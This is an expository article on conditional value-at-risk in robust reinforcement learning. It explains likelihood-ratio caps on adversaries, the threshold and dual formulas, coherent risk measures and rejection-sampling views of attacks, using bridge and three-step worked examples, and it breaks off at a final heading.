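# CVaR risk envelopes in robust reinforcement learning: likelihood-ratio bounds on adversaries and the choice of alpha

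## What does it mean to train a policy against an adversary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Training usually takes place in a simulator, because mistakes on real equipment are expensive. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce programs that keep working when the world differs from the simulator. One of its main methods is to train the program against an adversary that changes the conditions of the task to lower the reward. The adversary may be another learning program or only a mathematical construct, but in both cases the designer has to limit the changes it can make. One such limit comes from conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance. Under this limit, the adversary can multiply the simulator's probability for any course of events by at most a fixed factor.

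### A robot on a slippery floor

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), whose main parts are states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. One example is *Frozen Lake*, a toy problem from Gymnasium, a public library of test environments. A player must cross a grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one without falling into a hole. The state is the player's square, and the actions are moves in four directions. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. With a "success rate" of 3/4, for instance, a move upwards takes the player up with probability 3/4, and left or right with probability 1/8 each. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the player got there.

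An episode is one run from the start to the goal, a hole or a time limit. The return, Z, is the total reward of an episode, and many designers discount it so that later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Because the ice is random, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, and ordinary reinforcement learning is a search for the policy with the highest average return.

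A robot on a larger floor with the same kind of ice has two ways across. The short way is a narrow bridge that takes three moves, with holes on both sides, so any sideways slip ends the episode. The long way avoids the holes, so slips there do no harm, but the robot loses 2 points for taking it. Reaching the far side earns 10 points and falling earns none. If each move in the simulator succeeds with probability 0.95, the robot survives the bridge with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. The bridge then earns 8.57 points on average and the long way earns 8, so the best policy in the simulator takes the bridge.

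Suppose the success rate on the real floor is 90%. The chance of surviving the bridge drops to 0.729 and its average return to 7.29, well below the detour's. The detour already becomes the better route when the success rate falls to about 93%. An error of little more than two percentage points in the success rate is enough to make the policy wrong, because the robot runs the same risk three times and the errors multiply.

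### Why the best policy in a simulator can fail

Errors of this size are normal. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an MDP assumes the transition probabilities are known exactly, whereas in practice people estimate them from data. For robots, the floor is a known source of error. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list unpredictable changes of surface and friction among the things that simulators either ignore or replace with simple random noise. They distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's average returns in the two. For the bridge, the performance gap is 8.57 − 7.29 = 1.28 points. A large reality gap is acceptable if the policy is robust enough to keep the performance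 gap small.

Optimisation tends to widen the performance gap. A policy can score highly in a simulator because it is good or because the simulator errs in its favour, and searching for the highest score selects for both. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call it "simulator exploitation" and hold that powerful learning algorithms inevitably exploit even minor inaccuracies.

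*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows that a policy can earn a high return in a learned simulator and still fail in another model. Singh rebuilt a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts the next state of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, and trained walking policies in three of the rebuilt versions. Their imagined returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for a policy trained in the original developers' simulator. In a separate physics model, the three higher-scoring policies fell in every episode, while the lower-scoring one fell in 10%. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes had ended in a fall, because the recording used to train them contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls. Singh used no hardware, so the result covers only transfer from one model to another.

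### Bad luck and wrong models

The bridge poses two separate problems. The first is risk, which is bad luck under a correct model. Even if the simulator is exactly right, one crossing in seven ends in a hole. The second is robustness, because the floor may be more slippery than it is in the simulator. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) uses the standard names for the two sources of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be removed by any amount of data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks as data come in.

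Researchers long used different tools to handle bad luck and wrong models. Risk-sensitive methods address bad luck by replacing the average return with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Tutorial on Risk-averse Decision Making and Control*, describe risk aversion as a willingness to give up some expected reward for protection against large losses. Robust methods address wrong models by considering a set of models that could be true and picking the policy with the highest worst-case average return across them. Rigter notes that robust methods don't account for luck, since they average returns within each model regardless of how widely those returns vary from one run to the next.

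CVaR links protection against bad luck with protection against model error. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the CVaR of the return equals the average return under the worst possible errors in the transition probabilities, provided that the errors stay within a certain budget. Maximising CVaR therefore also protects against some wrong models. The equality is exact, but it holds for one particular way of measuring model error, and a model can be wrong in other ways.

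### The adversary as a mathematical object

For a fixed policy, a simulator assigns a probability to every possible episode. This distribution over episodes is the nominal model, P. An adversary replaces it by another distribution Q, chosen from some allowed set so as to make the average return as low as possible. The designer looks for the policy that does best in spite of this:

max over policies π of [ min over allowed Q of E_Q(Z) ]

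Here E_Q(Z) is the average return when episodes follow Q. The designer commits to a policy first, and the adversary then chooses Q in response. Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game between an agent and "nature", which picks the transition probabilities. The approach is useful even if nature isn't hostile, because a policy that performs acceptably against the worst Q in the set performs at least as well against every other Q in it, including the true one if the set contains it.

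Outside reinforcement learning, the same idea is called distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), places it between two older traditions. Stochastic programming optimises the average under a single probability distribution. Classical robust optimisation uses no probabilities and optimises for the worst value in a set, however improbable that value is. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for uncertainty about the distribution by seeking the decision with the best average under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set". The survey traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because the policy helps determine which episodes occur, so the nominal model, and with it the set of allowed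 distributions, changes whenever the policy does.

Adversaries differ in what they may touch. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks, sort disturbances by the point at which they enter:

- the agent's observations of the state or of the reward;
- the action, altered between the decision and its execution;
- the environment itself, for example the robot's own mass, the friction of the floor or the wind.

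Physical forces belong to the last group. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second learning program applies such forces to the simulated robot during training. Rigter reports that other versions of the method add noise to the agent's actions or periodically take control.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains why attacks on observations and attacks on transitions call for different defences. A policy whose actions change little when its input changes little helps against an adversary that corrupts what the agent observes. An adversary that changes the transitions acts after the agent has seen the true state and chosen its action, so this smoothness does not guarantee protection.

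In the CVaR theory, the adversary changes the probabilities of transitions and of whole episodes. On the bridge, it makes slips more frequent but doesn't tamper with the robot's camera. A push or an altered action matters in the theory only through how it changes where the robot is likely to end up next.

### Likelihood ratio, VaR and CVaR

The likelihood ratio, ξ = Q/P, measures how far Q departs from P. It is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of an outcome. If the simulator gives a fall from the bridge a probability of 14.3% and the adversary raises it to 28.5%, the ratio for falls is about 2. The ratio for safe crossings is then about 0.83, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

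The other two notions describe the low end of the return distribution. If the returns of many episodes are sorted from worst to best, the alpha-quantile is the return a fraction alpha of the way along the list. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level alpha is this quantile, and CVaR at level alpha is the mean return over the worst alpha fraction of episodes.

In 1,000 simulated crossings of the bridge, the robot falls about 143 times and arrives safely 857 times. With alpha set to 0.2, the worst fifth is 200 crossings. The 200th worst is a safe arrival, so VaR is 10, the same as if the robot never fell. CVaR is the average of all 200, which are 143 falls worth nothing and 57 arrivals worth 10 points each, or about 2.9. The detour returns 8 points every time, so its VaR and CVaR are both 8. A designer who uses CVaR at this level therefore chooses the detour, giving up about half a point on average compared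 with the bridge, which has the higher mean.

CVaR equals the ordinary mean at alpha = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as alpha falls towards 0 (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*).

On the same floor, suppose the adversary can multiply the probability of any episode by up to 5, which is 1/0.2. It does the most damage by raising the chance of a fall from 14.3% to 71.3%. The average return of the bridge then drops to about 2.9, which is the CVaR just computed. This is a small case of the theorem of Chow and colleagues, and the ratios that such an adversary may use make up the risk envelope. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) trains policies against this kind of adversary, which reweights whole episodes.

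### Why the adversary needs a limit

An adversary without limits makes the worst possible event certain. The robot slips on its first step onto the bridge every time. The detour is not safe either, because an adversary that can choose any transition can send the robot from any square into any hole. The bridge is then worth 0 points and the detour −2, while a robot that never sets out also gets 0. If a fall carries even the slightest penalty, standing still becomes the best policy. If the adversary can also throw a stationary robot into a hole, all policies are equally bad and training cannot improve on any of them.

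Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, state generally that once the set of allowed disturbances is large enough, every action in every state has the same minimal value, which leaves no reward signal to learn from. The policy can suffer before that point. In their grid world, with one rewarded goal and several penalised cells, a standard robust planning method facing a rather large set of disturbances produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal.

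Their paper also uses the example of a narrow bridge, and distinguishes two cases. If the agent can take another route at a small loss of reward, an attack near the bridge is useful because it teaches the agent to go around. If the bridge is the only way across, the attack must be weak enough that the agent can still cross, or training fails. But if the attack is too weak, the agent learns nothing about disturbances.

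A cap on the likelihood ratio can strike this balance, but only if its size suits the task. If the detour is closed, the robot can cross only by the bridge, where it has a one-in-seven chance of falling without an adversary. With a cap of 5, the robot still arrives in 29% of crossings, and setting out is better than standing still. With a cap of just over 7, the adversary can make a fall certain, and the robot is no better off than with no cap.

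## How does conditional value-at-risk define a set of adversaries?

On the slippery bridge, the mean return over the worst fifth of crossings equaled the average return under an adversary that could multiply any probability by up to 5. The reason is easier to see in a game with only eight possible episodes.

### Three steps and eight episodes

An agent takes three steps. Each step independently gives a reward of 1 (a success, S) with probability 1/2 and a reward of 0 (a failure, F) otherwise. The eight possible episodes, from FFF to SSS, each have probability 1/8. The return Z is the number of successes. It is 0 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 3/8, 2 with probability 3/8 and 3 with probability 1/8, so the nominal mean is 1.5.

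At alpha = 1/2, the worst half of the probability consists of FFF and the three episodes with one success. Their average return, and so the CVaR, is 0.75. At alpha = 1/8, the worst fraction is FFF alone and the CVaR is 0. In both cases, the worst fraction includes either all or none of the episodes with a given return.

At alpha = 1/4, CVaR is the average return over the worst 1/4 of the probability. FFF, the episode with three failures, supplies 1/8. The other 1/8 comes from the episodes with one success, which have a total probability of 3/8, so CVaR counts only a third of that probability. Half of the tail then has a return of 0 and half has a return of 1, which gives a CVaR of 0.5.

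### When the quantile falls inside an outcome

At alpha = 1/4, the VaR is 1 and the CVaR is 0.5. A common shorthand for CVaR, "the mean of the returns below VaR", gives the wrong value here whether we count only returns strictly below 1, which have a mean of 0, or also include returns equal to 1, which raises the mean to 0.75.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the general relation. If no single value of the return has positive probability at the quantile, both readings equal CVaR and the shorthand is harmless. If one does, CVaR splits that value's probability and takes only the share that brings the tail up to exactly alpha. In terms of returns, and provided that something worse than VaR can happen, their result is

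CVaR = λ · VaR + (1 − λ) · E[Z | Z < VaR], where λ = (alpha − P(Z < VaR)) / alpha

In the three-step game at alpha = 1/4, λ is 1/2, so CVaR is halfway between 1 and 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this formula surprising because neither of the two quantities it mixes behaves well as a measure of risk on its own.

In reinforcement learning, single return values usually have positive probability, so the mean of the returns at or below VaR can differ from CVaR. Without discounting, every episode of *Frozen Lake* returns 0 or 1, and any finite batch of simulated episodes has finitely many returns. The error can be large. In the bridge example, CVaR at alpha = 0.2 was about 2.9, but VaR is the highest return, so the mean at or below VaR is the mean of all returns, 8.57, which gives falls no extra weight.

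Splitting also keeps CVaR from jumping when the designer adjusts alpha. In the three-step game, the mean at or below VaR jumps from 0 to 0.75 as alpha passes 1/8, then stays there until alpha reaches 1/2. CVaR rises gradually over the same range, as 1 − 1/(8 · alpha). Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR varies continuously with alpha for every distribution with a finite mean. Godbout and Durand use an equivalent definition that shows why. They define CVaR at level alpha as the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to alpha, and a jump in VaR at a single level has no width, so it can't make the average jump.

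### A formula with a threshold

To compute CVaR from its definition, one has to find the quantile first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that makes this unnecessary. They wrote it for losses; for returns it becomes

CVaR(Z) = max over z of { z − (1/alpha) · E[max(z − Z, 0)] }

The number z is a trial threshold, and max(z − Z, 0) is the amount by which an episode falls short of it. Raising z by a small amount δ increases the first term by δ. It also increases the shortfall of every episode at or below z by δ, so the subtracted term grows by about δ · P(Z ≤ z)/alpha. The expression in braces therefore rises while P(Z ≤ z) is smaller than alpha and falls once it is larger. It reaches its maximum at the alpha-quantile, which is VaR, and its value there is CVaR.

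In the three-step game with alpha = 1/4, the expression equals 0 at z = 0, 0.5 at z = 1 and −0.5 at z = 2. It is linear between these points, so its maximum is 0.5, at z = 1. With alpha = 1/2, every threshold from 1 to 2 gives the maximum, 0.75, because any number in this range has half of the probability on each side and could serve as the quantile. Godbout and Durand's definition of VaR would give 1 here, and the definition in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives 2. CVaR is the same under both definitions.

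The 1999 proof covered only distributions without jumps. The 2002 paper extended it to all distributions with a finite mean, including those of the three-step game and the bridge. It also explained why CVaR is easier to work with than VaR. CVaR is the best value in an optimisation problem, and VaR is a point at which the problem reaches that value. Best values respond much more smoothly to changes in the data than best points do. At alpha = 1/2, where the top is flat between 1 and 2, a tiny change in alpha moves the best threshold from 1 to 2 but hardly changes the height of the peak.

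A designer who can't write down the distribution of returns can estimate the expectation in the formula by averaging over simulated episodes. Because the searches for the best policy and the best threshold are both maximisations, the designer can also do them together instead of recomputing VaR for each policy.

### A formula with an adversary

The second formula for CVaR, its dual, contains the adversary:

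CVaR(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/alpha and E[ξ] = 1

The expectations are under the nominal model P, and ξ is the likelihood ratio Q/P, so E[ξZ] is the average return under the adversary's distribution Q. ξ can't be negative and must have mean 1, because Q has to be a probability distribution. The cap of 1/alpha is the only condition that restricts the adversary further, and it means that no outcome can be more than 1/alpha times as likely under Q as under P. The ratios that satisfy all the conditions form the risk envelope of CVaR.

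Hau and colleagues state the threshold formula and the dual in one equation and refer to standard duality arguments for the proof. With finitely many outcomes, an elementary argument is enough. The possible returns, from worst to best, are z₁ < z₂ < … < z_N, with nominal probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The adversary chooses new probabilities q₁, …, q_N to minimize the expected return q₁z₁ + … + q_N z_N. The new probabilities must add up to 1, and no q_k may exceed p_k/alpha.

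Suppose that the adversary has left some bad outcome i below its cap while a better outcome j still has some probability. Moving a small amount ε from j to i lowers the average return by ε(z_j − z_i), so the original plan was not the most damaging one. The most damaging plan leaves no such pair. It raises the worst outcome to its cap, then the next worst, and so on until the adversary has no probability left to place. Each outcome at its cap absorbs 1/alpha times its nominal probability, so the adversary runs out exactly when the outcomes covered have a nominal probability of alpha. The worst-case ratio is therefore

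- 1/alpha for returns below VaR;
- (alpha − P(Z < VaR)) / (alpha · P(Z = VaR)) for a return equal to VaR;
- 0 for returns above VaR.

The average return under this ratio is the mean of the worst alpha fraction of returns. The value at the quantile gets only partial weight because, in the dual, that is all the probability the adversary has left after raising the ratio to its cap on every worse return.

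A short calculation connects the dual with the threshold formula. For every allowed ξ and every threshold z,

E[ξZ] = z − E[ξ(z − Z)] ≥ z − (1/alpha) · E[max(z − Z, 0)]

The equality holds because ξ has mean 1, and the inequality holds because ξ lies between 0 and 1/alpha. Any threshold therefore gives a lower bound on the average return under every permitted attack. The highest of these bounds equals the average return under the most damaging attack, and this value is CVaR. A poorly chosen threshold gives a bound that is too low but still valid, whereas testing the policy against a suboptimal attack makes it look safer than it is.

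For the three-step game, the worst-case distributions are as follows.

| Return | Episodes | Nominal probability | alpha = 1/2 (cap 2) | alpha = 1/4 (cap 4) | alpha = 1/8 (cap 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | FFF | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | SFF, FSF, FFS | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | SSF, SFS, FSS | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | SSS | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean return | | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

At alpha = 1/2, the adversary doubles the probability of FFF, SFF, FSF and FFS from 1/8 to 1/4 each and reduces the probability of the other four episodes to zero. The mean return is then 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75. The steps are no longer independent under this distribution, because a success in one step guarantees failure in the other two.

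At alpha = 1/4, the adversary gives half of the probability to FFF and the rest to the three episodes with one success. The split among those three doesn't affect CVaR, because their returns are equal. The adversary can divide it evenly, with a ratio of 4/3 for each, or give all of it to SFF, whose ratio then reaches the cap of 4. Several worst-case distributions can therefore produce the same CVaR.

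If the return has zero probability of equalling VaR exactly, the middle case disappears and the worst-case ratio is 1/alpha for episodes with returns below VaR and 0 for those above it. The most damaging Q is then P conditioned on the worst alpha fraction of episodes, which keep their relative probabilities.

The sources use other conventions. Chow and colleagues work with costs, so their adversary maximises where the one here minimises. Rockafellar's (2007) tutorial, *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, also uses costs, and its level is 1 − alpha, so a level of 0.95 there is an alpha of 0.05 here. The cap in that convention should be 1/(1 − level), but the tutorial prints 1/level. This must be a slip, because as the level goes to 0, its CVaR approaches the ordinary mean, but the printed cap would no longer constrain the adversary.

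### Every coherent risk measure has an adversary

Other risk measures also have a dual of this kind. The general result grew out of banking regulation. In the late 1990s, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, examined the rules that exchanges and regulators used to decide how much capital a risky position requires. They proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Let ρ(Z) be the score that a measure gives to an uncertain return, with higher scores better. The properties are then:

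- Adding a certain amount c to the return raises the score by c.
- If Z is never lower than Z′, then ρ(Z) is at least ρ(Z′).
- Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- ρ(Z + Z′) is at least ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

The last property accounts for diversification by requiring that the risk of two positions held together be no more than the sum of their separate risks. Otherwise, a bank could reduce its total measured risk just by splitting itself into pieces.

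Rockafellar uses a slightly different list, which includes a technical condition on limits. His theorem is that a measure is coherent if and only if ρ(Z) is the lowest value of E[ξZ] over some non-empty, closed and convex set of likelihood ratios ξ. Closed means that the set contains its own limits, and convex means that it contains any mixture of two of its members. Each coherent measure has exactly one such set, and this set is the general form of the risk envelope. Choosing a coherent risk measure is therefore the same as choosing which likelihood ratios an adversary may use.

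A worst case over a set of distributions has all four properties. The last one holds because an adversary that attacks the sum of Z and Z′ has to use one ratio for both, while separate attacks can use the most damaging ratio for each. The attack on the sum therefore can't do more damage than the two separate attacks together.

The proof of the converse, that every coherent measure comes from such a set, uses convex analysis. The third and fourth properties make ρ a concave function that scales with its argument, and any such function that also meets the condition on limits is the minimum of a family of linear functions. Each linear function is a weighted sum of the return over outcomes. The second property rules out negative weights and the first makes the weights add up to one, so the weights are the probabilities of some distribution Q.

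The ordinary mean and the worst case are the two extremes. The mean is a coherent risk measure whose envelope contains only ξ = 1, the adversary that changes nothing. The envelope of the worst case contains every likelihood ratio. The CVaR envelope lies between them and grows from the first towards the second as alpha falls from 1 to 0. Rockafellar gives another intermediate example, in which the designer divides the possible outcomes into groups and fixes the total probability of each group. The adversary can then redistribute probability in any way within a group. The envelope of entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) limits the KL divergence of Q from P instead of the largest likelihood ratio.

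Some authors have questioned the third property, since doubling a very large loss may more than double the harm. Rockafellar shows that a modified form of the theorem holds without it, in which each distribution the adversary might pick carries its own penalty. Some distributions then count for less without being forbidden, so the set has a gradual edge.

According to Rockafellar's history of the subject, Artzner and colleagues had a version of the theorem for finitely many outcomes, and Delbaen extended it to infinitely many. The term "risk envelope" first appeared in a working paper by Rockafellar and co-authors, which also derived the envelope of CVaR. Rockafellar adds that the theory at first had no good example of practical use. CVaR became that example after Pflug proved its coherence for the threshold formula, and Rockafellar and Uryasev and, separately, Acerbi and Tasche then proved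 it for distributions with jumps. Chow and colleagues later brought the envelope into Markov decision processes.

### Why VaR has no risk envelope

VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth. Suppose two robots independently cross separate bridges of the kind described earlier, and the designer adds up their points. At alpha = 0.2, each robot has a VaR of 10, as before. The probability that at least one robot falls is about 0.265, which exceeds alpha, but both fall only 2% of the time. The VaR of the total is therefore 10, although the separate VaRs add up to 20.

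No set of adversaries can produce these VaR values. If one did, each robot's VaR of 10 would be its lowest average return over the set, so every distribution in the set would give each robot an average of at least 10. Since a robot can earn at most 10, both robots would be certain to arrive under every distribution in the set, and the total return would always be 20. The VaR of the total would then be 20 rather than its actual value of 10.

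CVaR passes the same test. It is about 2.9 for each robot and about 9.0 for the two together, which is more than the sum of 5.7, because both robots are unlikely to fall. The faulty shorthand, the mean at or below VaR, fails the test, as VaR does. It gives 8.57 for each robot but only 9.2 for the pair. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out in the 2002 paper that both readings of the shorthand lack coherence when the distribution has jumps, and that this was not widely known. A designer who estimates CVaR by averaging all sampled returns up to the quantile may therefore be optimising a quantity that corresponds to no set of adversaries.

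### The envelope moves with the policy

The ratio ξ = 1 belongs to the CVaR envelope at every alpha, so the permitted distributions always include the nominal model. Godbout and Durand therefore define the envelope around the policy's own distribution over histories, so it changes with the policy.

The same alpha can give the adversary a strong attack against one policy and none against another. In the example of the robot on the slippery floor, a cap of 5 lets the adversary make falls from the bridge five times as likely. If the policy takes the long way round, the simulator gives a fall a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by five, so no permitted distribution contains a fall.

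The same effect appears in the three-step game if the agent can also choose a safe step, which pays 0.4 for certain. Three safe steps give only one possible episode, with a return of 1.2. That episode has probability 1, so ξ must equal 1 to have a mean of 1, and CVaR is 1.2 at every alpha. Three risky steps have a higher mean return, 1.5, but a CVaR of 0.75 at alpha = 1/2. The risky policy has the higher CVaR only when alpha is above about 0.78.

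Maximising CVaR therefore scores each policy against reweightings of the episodes it produces, rather than against one fixed list of possible worlds shared by all policies. A policy's score can improve if it earns more in its bad episodes, or if its outcomes depend less on chance, which gives the adversary less to reweight.

This complication doesn't arise in the financial problems for which Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the threshold formula, because their model assumes that the investor's decision doesn't affect the probabilities of market outcomes. A different portfolio changes the loss from each outcome, and with it the order of the outcomes from best to worst, but P stays the same. They note in their 2002 paper that this independence is essential for their main results on convexity, which ensures that every local optimum is global and lets linear programming solve many portfolio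 problems. In reinforcement learning, the policy can affect the probabilities. Both formulas for CVaR remain valid for each fixed policy, and the designer can still search for a policy and a threshold together, but the convexity results no longer guarantee that the search ends at the best policy.

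## Why does a likelihood-ratio bound keep an attack realistic?

The CVaR envelope restricts the adversary only by capping the likelihood ratio at 1/alpha. An attack within this cap is realistic in that one attacked episode could be mistaken for bad luck in the simulator. Events that are impossible in the simulator stay impossible, and no rare event or whole episode becomes more than 1/alpha times as likely. The argument is weaker when the same attack continues over many episodes, or when the simulator is wrong.

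### Impossible events stay impossible

The adversary can change the nominal model only by multiplying its probabilities. For any event A, such as a fall, the probability under attack is

Q(A) = E[ξ · 1_A]

The probability of an event A under the adversary is Q(A) = E_P[ξ 1_A], where 1_A is 1 in episodes where A happens and 0 otherwise. If P(A) is zero, Q(A) is therefore zero too, whatever ξ is. This property is called absolute continuity. On *Frozen Lake*, where slips are always sideways, no permitted attack can make the player slide backwards. For a continuous quantity such as wind speed, every exact value has probability zero, so the rule is applied to ranges. If the simulator never produces gusts above 10 metres per second, the adversary can't produce them either.

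Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, train an adversary of this kind alongside the policy. At each step it can shift probability only among next states that the agent could already reach. Their theory requires random transitions, because in a deterministic simulator the adversary would have nothing to change. Some other limits on an adversary allow new events. For example, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) limits the total-variation distance from the nominal model, so its sets can include transitions to states that the nominal model never reaches.

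Absolute continuity is a weak restriction on its own. Without a cap, an adversary could still turn a one-in-a-billion accident into a certainty.

### Rare events stay fairly rare

Because ξ never exceeds 1/alpha, the formula for Q(A) gives

Q(A) ≤ P(A) / alpha

At alpha = 0.05 the factor is 20, so a motor fault that occurs in one nominal episode in a million occurs in at most one in 50,000 under attack. The inequality also covers coincidences. If two sensors fail independently, each in one episode in a thousand, both fail in one episode in a million, and the adversary can raise that to at most one in 50,000.

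By the same reasoning, an attack can raise the average of any quantity that is never negative, such as the cost of repairs, to at most 1/alpha times its nominal average. Suppose the motor fault reduces the return by 10,000 points. By making it 20 times as likely, the adversary lowers the average return by only about 0.2 points. A policy trained against this adversary therefore won't learn to stay still because of such an unlikely fault, but it also gets little practice in avoiding one.

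The inequality also limits how well any test can detect an attack from a single episode. Suppose a test raises a false alarm in 1% of nominal episodes. The alarm is itself an event, so the inequality applies to it, and at alpha = 0.05 the test raises an alarm in at most 20% of attacked episodes.

The cap is one-sided, however. It limits how far the adversary can raise a probability, but the lower limit on the ratio is zero. Applying the inequality to the event that A doesn't happen gives

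Q(A) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(A)) / alpha

The bound prevents the adversary from eliminating an event only if the event is already very common. At alpha = 0.05, a success that occurs in 99% of nominal episodes still occurs in at least 80% under attack, but the adversary can eliminate a success that occurs in 95% of nominal episodes.

### Every attack is a selection of nominal episodes

A designer can produce any attack in the envelope by simulating ordinary episodes and discarding some of them. The method is rejection sampling, which Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace to John von Neumann's work of 1951. For an attack with likelihood ratio ξ, it works as follows:

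1. Draw an episode from the nominal model.
2. Keep it with probability alpha · ξ, where ξ is the ratio for that episode.
3. If it is not kept, discard it and draw again.

The second step is possible because the cap keeps alpha · ξ from exceeding 1. The probability of keeping a drawn episode is E[alpha · ξ], which equals alpha because ξ has mean 1. The probability that a drawn episode belongs to an event A and is kept is E[alpha · ξ · 1_A], or alpha · Q(A). Dividing the second probability by the first gives Q(A), the probability that a kept episode belongs to A, so the kept episodes follow the adversary's distribution exactly. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) uses the same calculation for a different problem, in which an adversary with a capped likelihood ratio picks the examples that a program must learn from.

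In the three-step game at alpha = 1/4, the designer keeps every FFF episode, keeps each one-success episode with probability 1/3, and discards the rest. This keeps 1/8 + 3/8 · 1/3 = 1/4 of all episodes. Half of the kept episodes are FFF, as in the worst-case distribution found earlier.

The reverse also holds. If a rule keeps each episode with a probability a that may depend on everything that happened in it, and keeps a fraction alpha of nominal episodes on average, then the likelihood ratio of the kept episodes is a/alpha, which lies between 0 and 1/alpha and has mean 1. The CVaR envelope is therefore exactly the set of attacks available to someone who can delete simulated episodes but not edit them, and who must keep a fraction alpha on average. The simulator produced every episode that remains, and the attack changes only how often such episodes appear.

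At alpha = 0.05, the method needs 20 draws on average for each episode it keeps. The chance that it keeps none of k draws is 0.95^k, so 59 ordinary episodes are enough for a better than 95% chance that at least one can serve as an exact sample from the attack. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) uses a similar construction to place an adversary's choice among independent nominal draws, which lets results about ordinary random data carry over to adversarial data.

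Interpreting an attack as a selection from nominal episodes depends on a likelihood-ratio cap that holds for every episode. Block and Polyanskiy show that without such a cap, it can be impossible to reproduce the target distribution exactly by selecting from nominal samples, even if the KL divergence or another average measure of its distance from the nominal model is finite.

Rejection sampling also requires less access to the simulator. A designer can use it to sample the worst-case attack with only the returns of simulated episodes and a good estimate of VaR, whereas the theoretical guarantee of Godbout and colleagues holds only if their adversary can access and alter the simulator's transition probabilities. However, at alpha = 0.05, the designer must simulate 20 episodes to the end for every one that the policy trains on.

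### Keeping the worst of N episodes

In a simpler attack that doesn't require VaR, the designer simulates N episodes and keeps the one with the lowest return. An episode can be kept only if it appears among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times its nominal probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most N, so the attack belongs to the envelope for alpha = 1/N.

Exact formulas come from research on language models, where a common technique is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting probabilities for finitely many answers with different scores. With the direction reversed, the worst of N episodes has return z with probability

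P(Z ≥ z)^N − P(Z > z)^N

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the likelihood ratio itself for continuous scores. After the same reversal, it is N · P(Z > z)^(N−1), which starts at N for the lowest returns and declines smoothly as returns improve. The most damaging attack in the envelope has a ratio of N on all of the worst 1/N of episodes and zero on the rest.

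In the three-step game, the two attacks compare as follows for N = 2 and alpha = 1/2.

| Return | Nominal probability | Worst of two episodes | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/64 | 15/64 | 16/64 |
| 1 | 24/64 | 33/64 | 48/64 |
| 2 | 24/64 | 15/64 | 0 |
| 3 | 8/64 | 1/64 | 0 |
| Mean return | 1.5 | 1.03 | 0.75 |

Keeping the worst of two draws is the milder attack because it keeps a good episode when both draws are good. It also discards a bad episode when both are bad. With N = 20 draws and continuous returns, only 64% of the kept episodes come from the worst 5%, because the other 36% of batches contain no episode that bad.

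The gap matters to a designer who estimates CVaR by averaging these worst episodes. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the worst of 20 averages 4.8, nearly double the true CVaR of 2.5 at alpha = 0.05. Taking the worst of 39 would lower the average to 2.5, but the likelihood ratio for the lowest returns would then approach 39, well above the cap of 20.

The same bound can restrict an agent's own choices. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the "quantilizer" of MIRI's Jessica Taylor, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 10% of actions in a trusted distribution. Its expected cost is then at most ten times that of the distribution.

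### How long an attack can pass for bad luck

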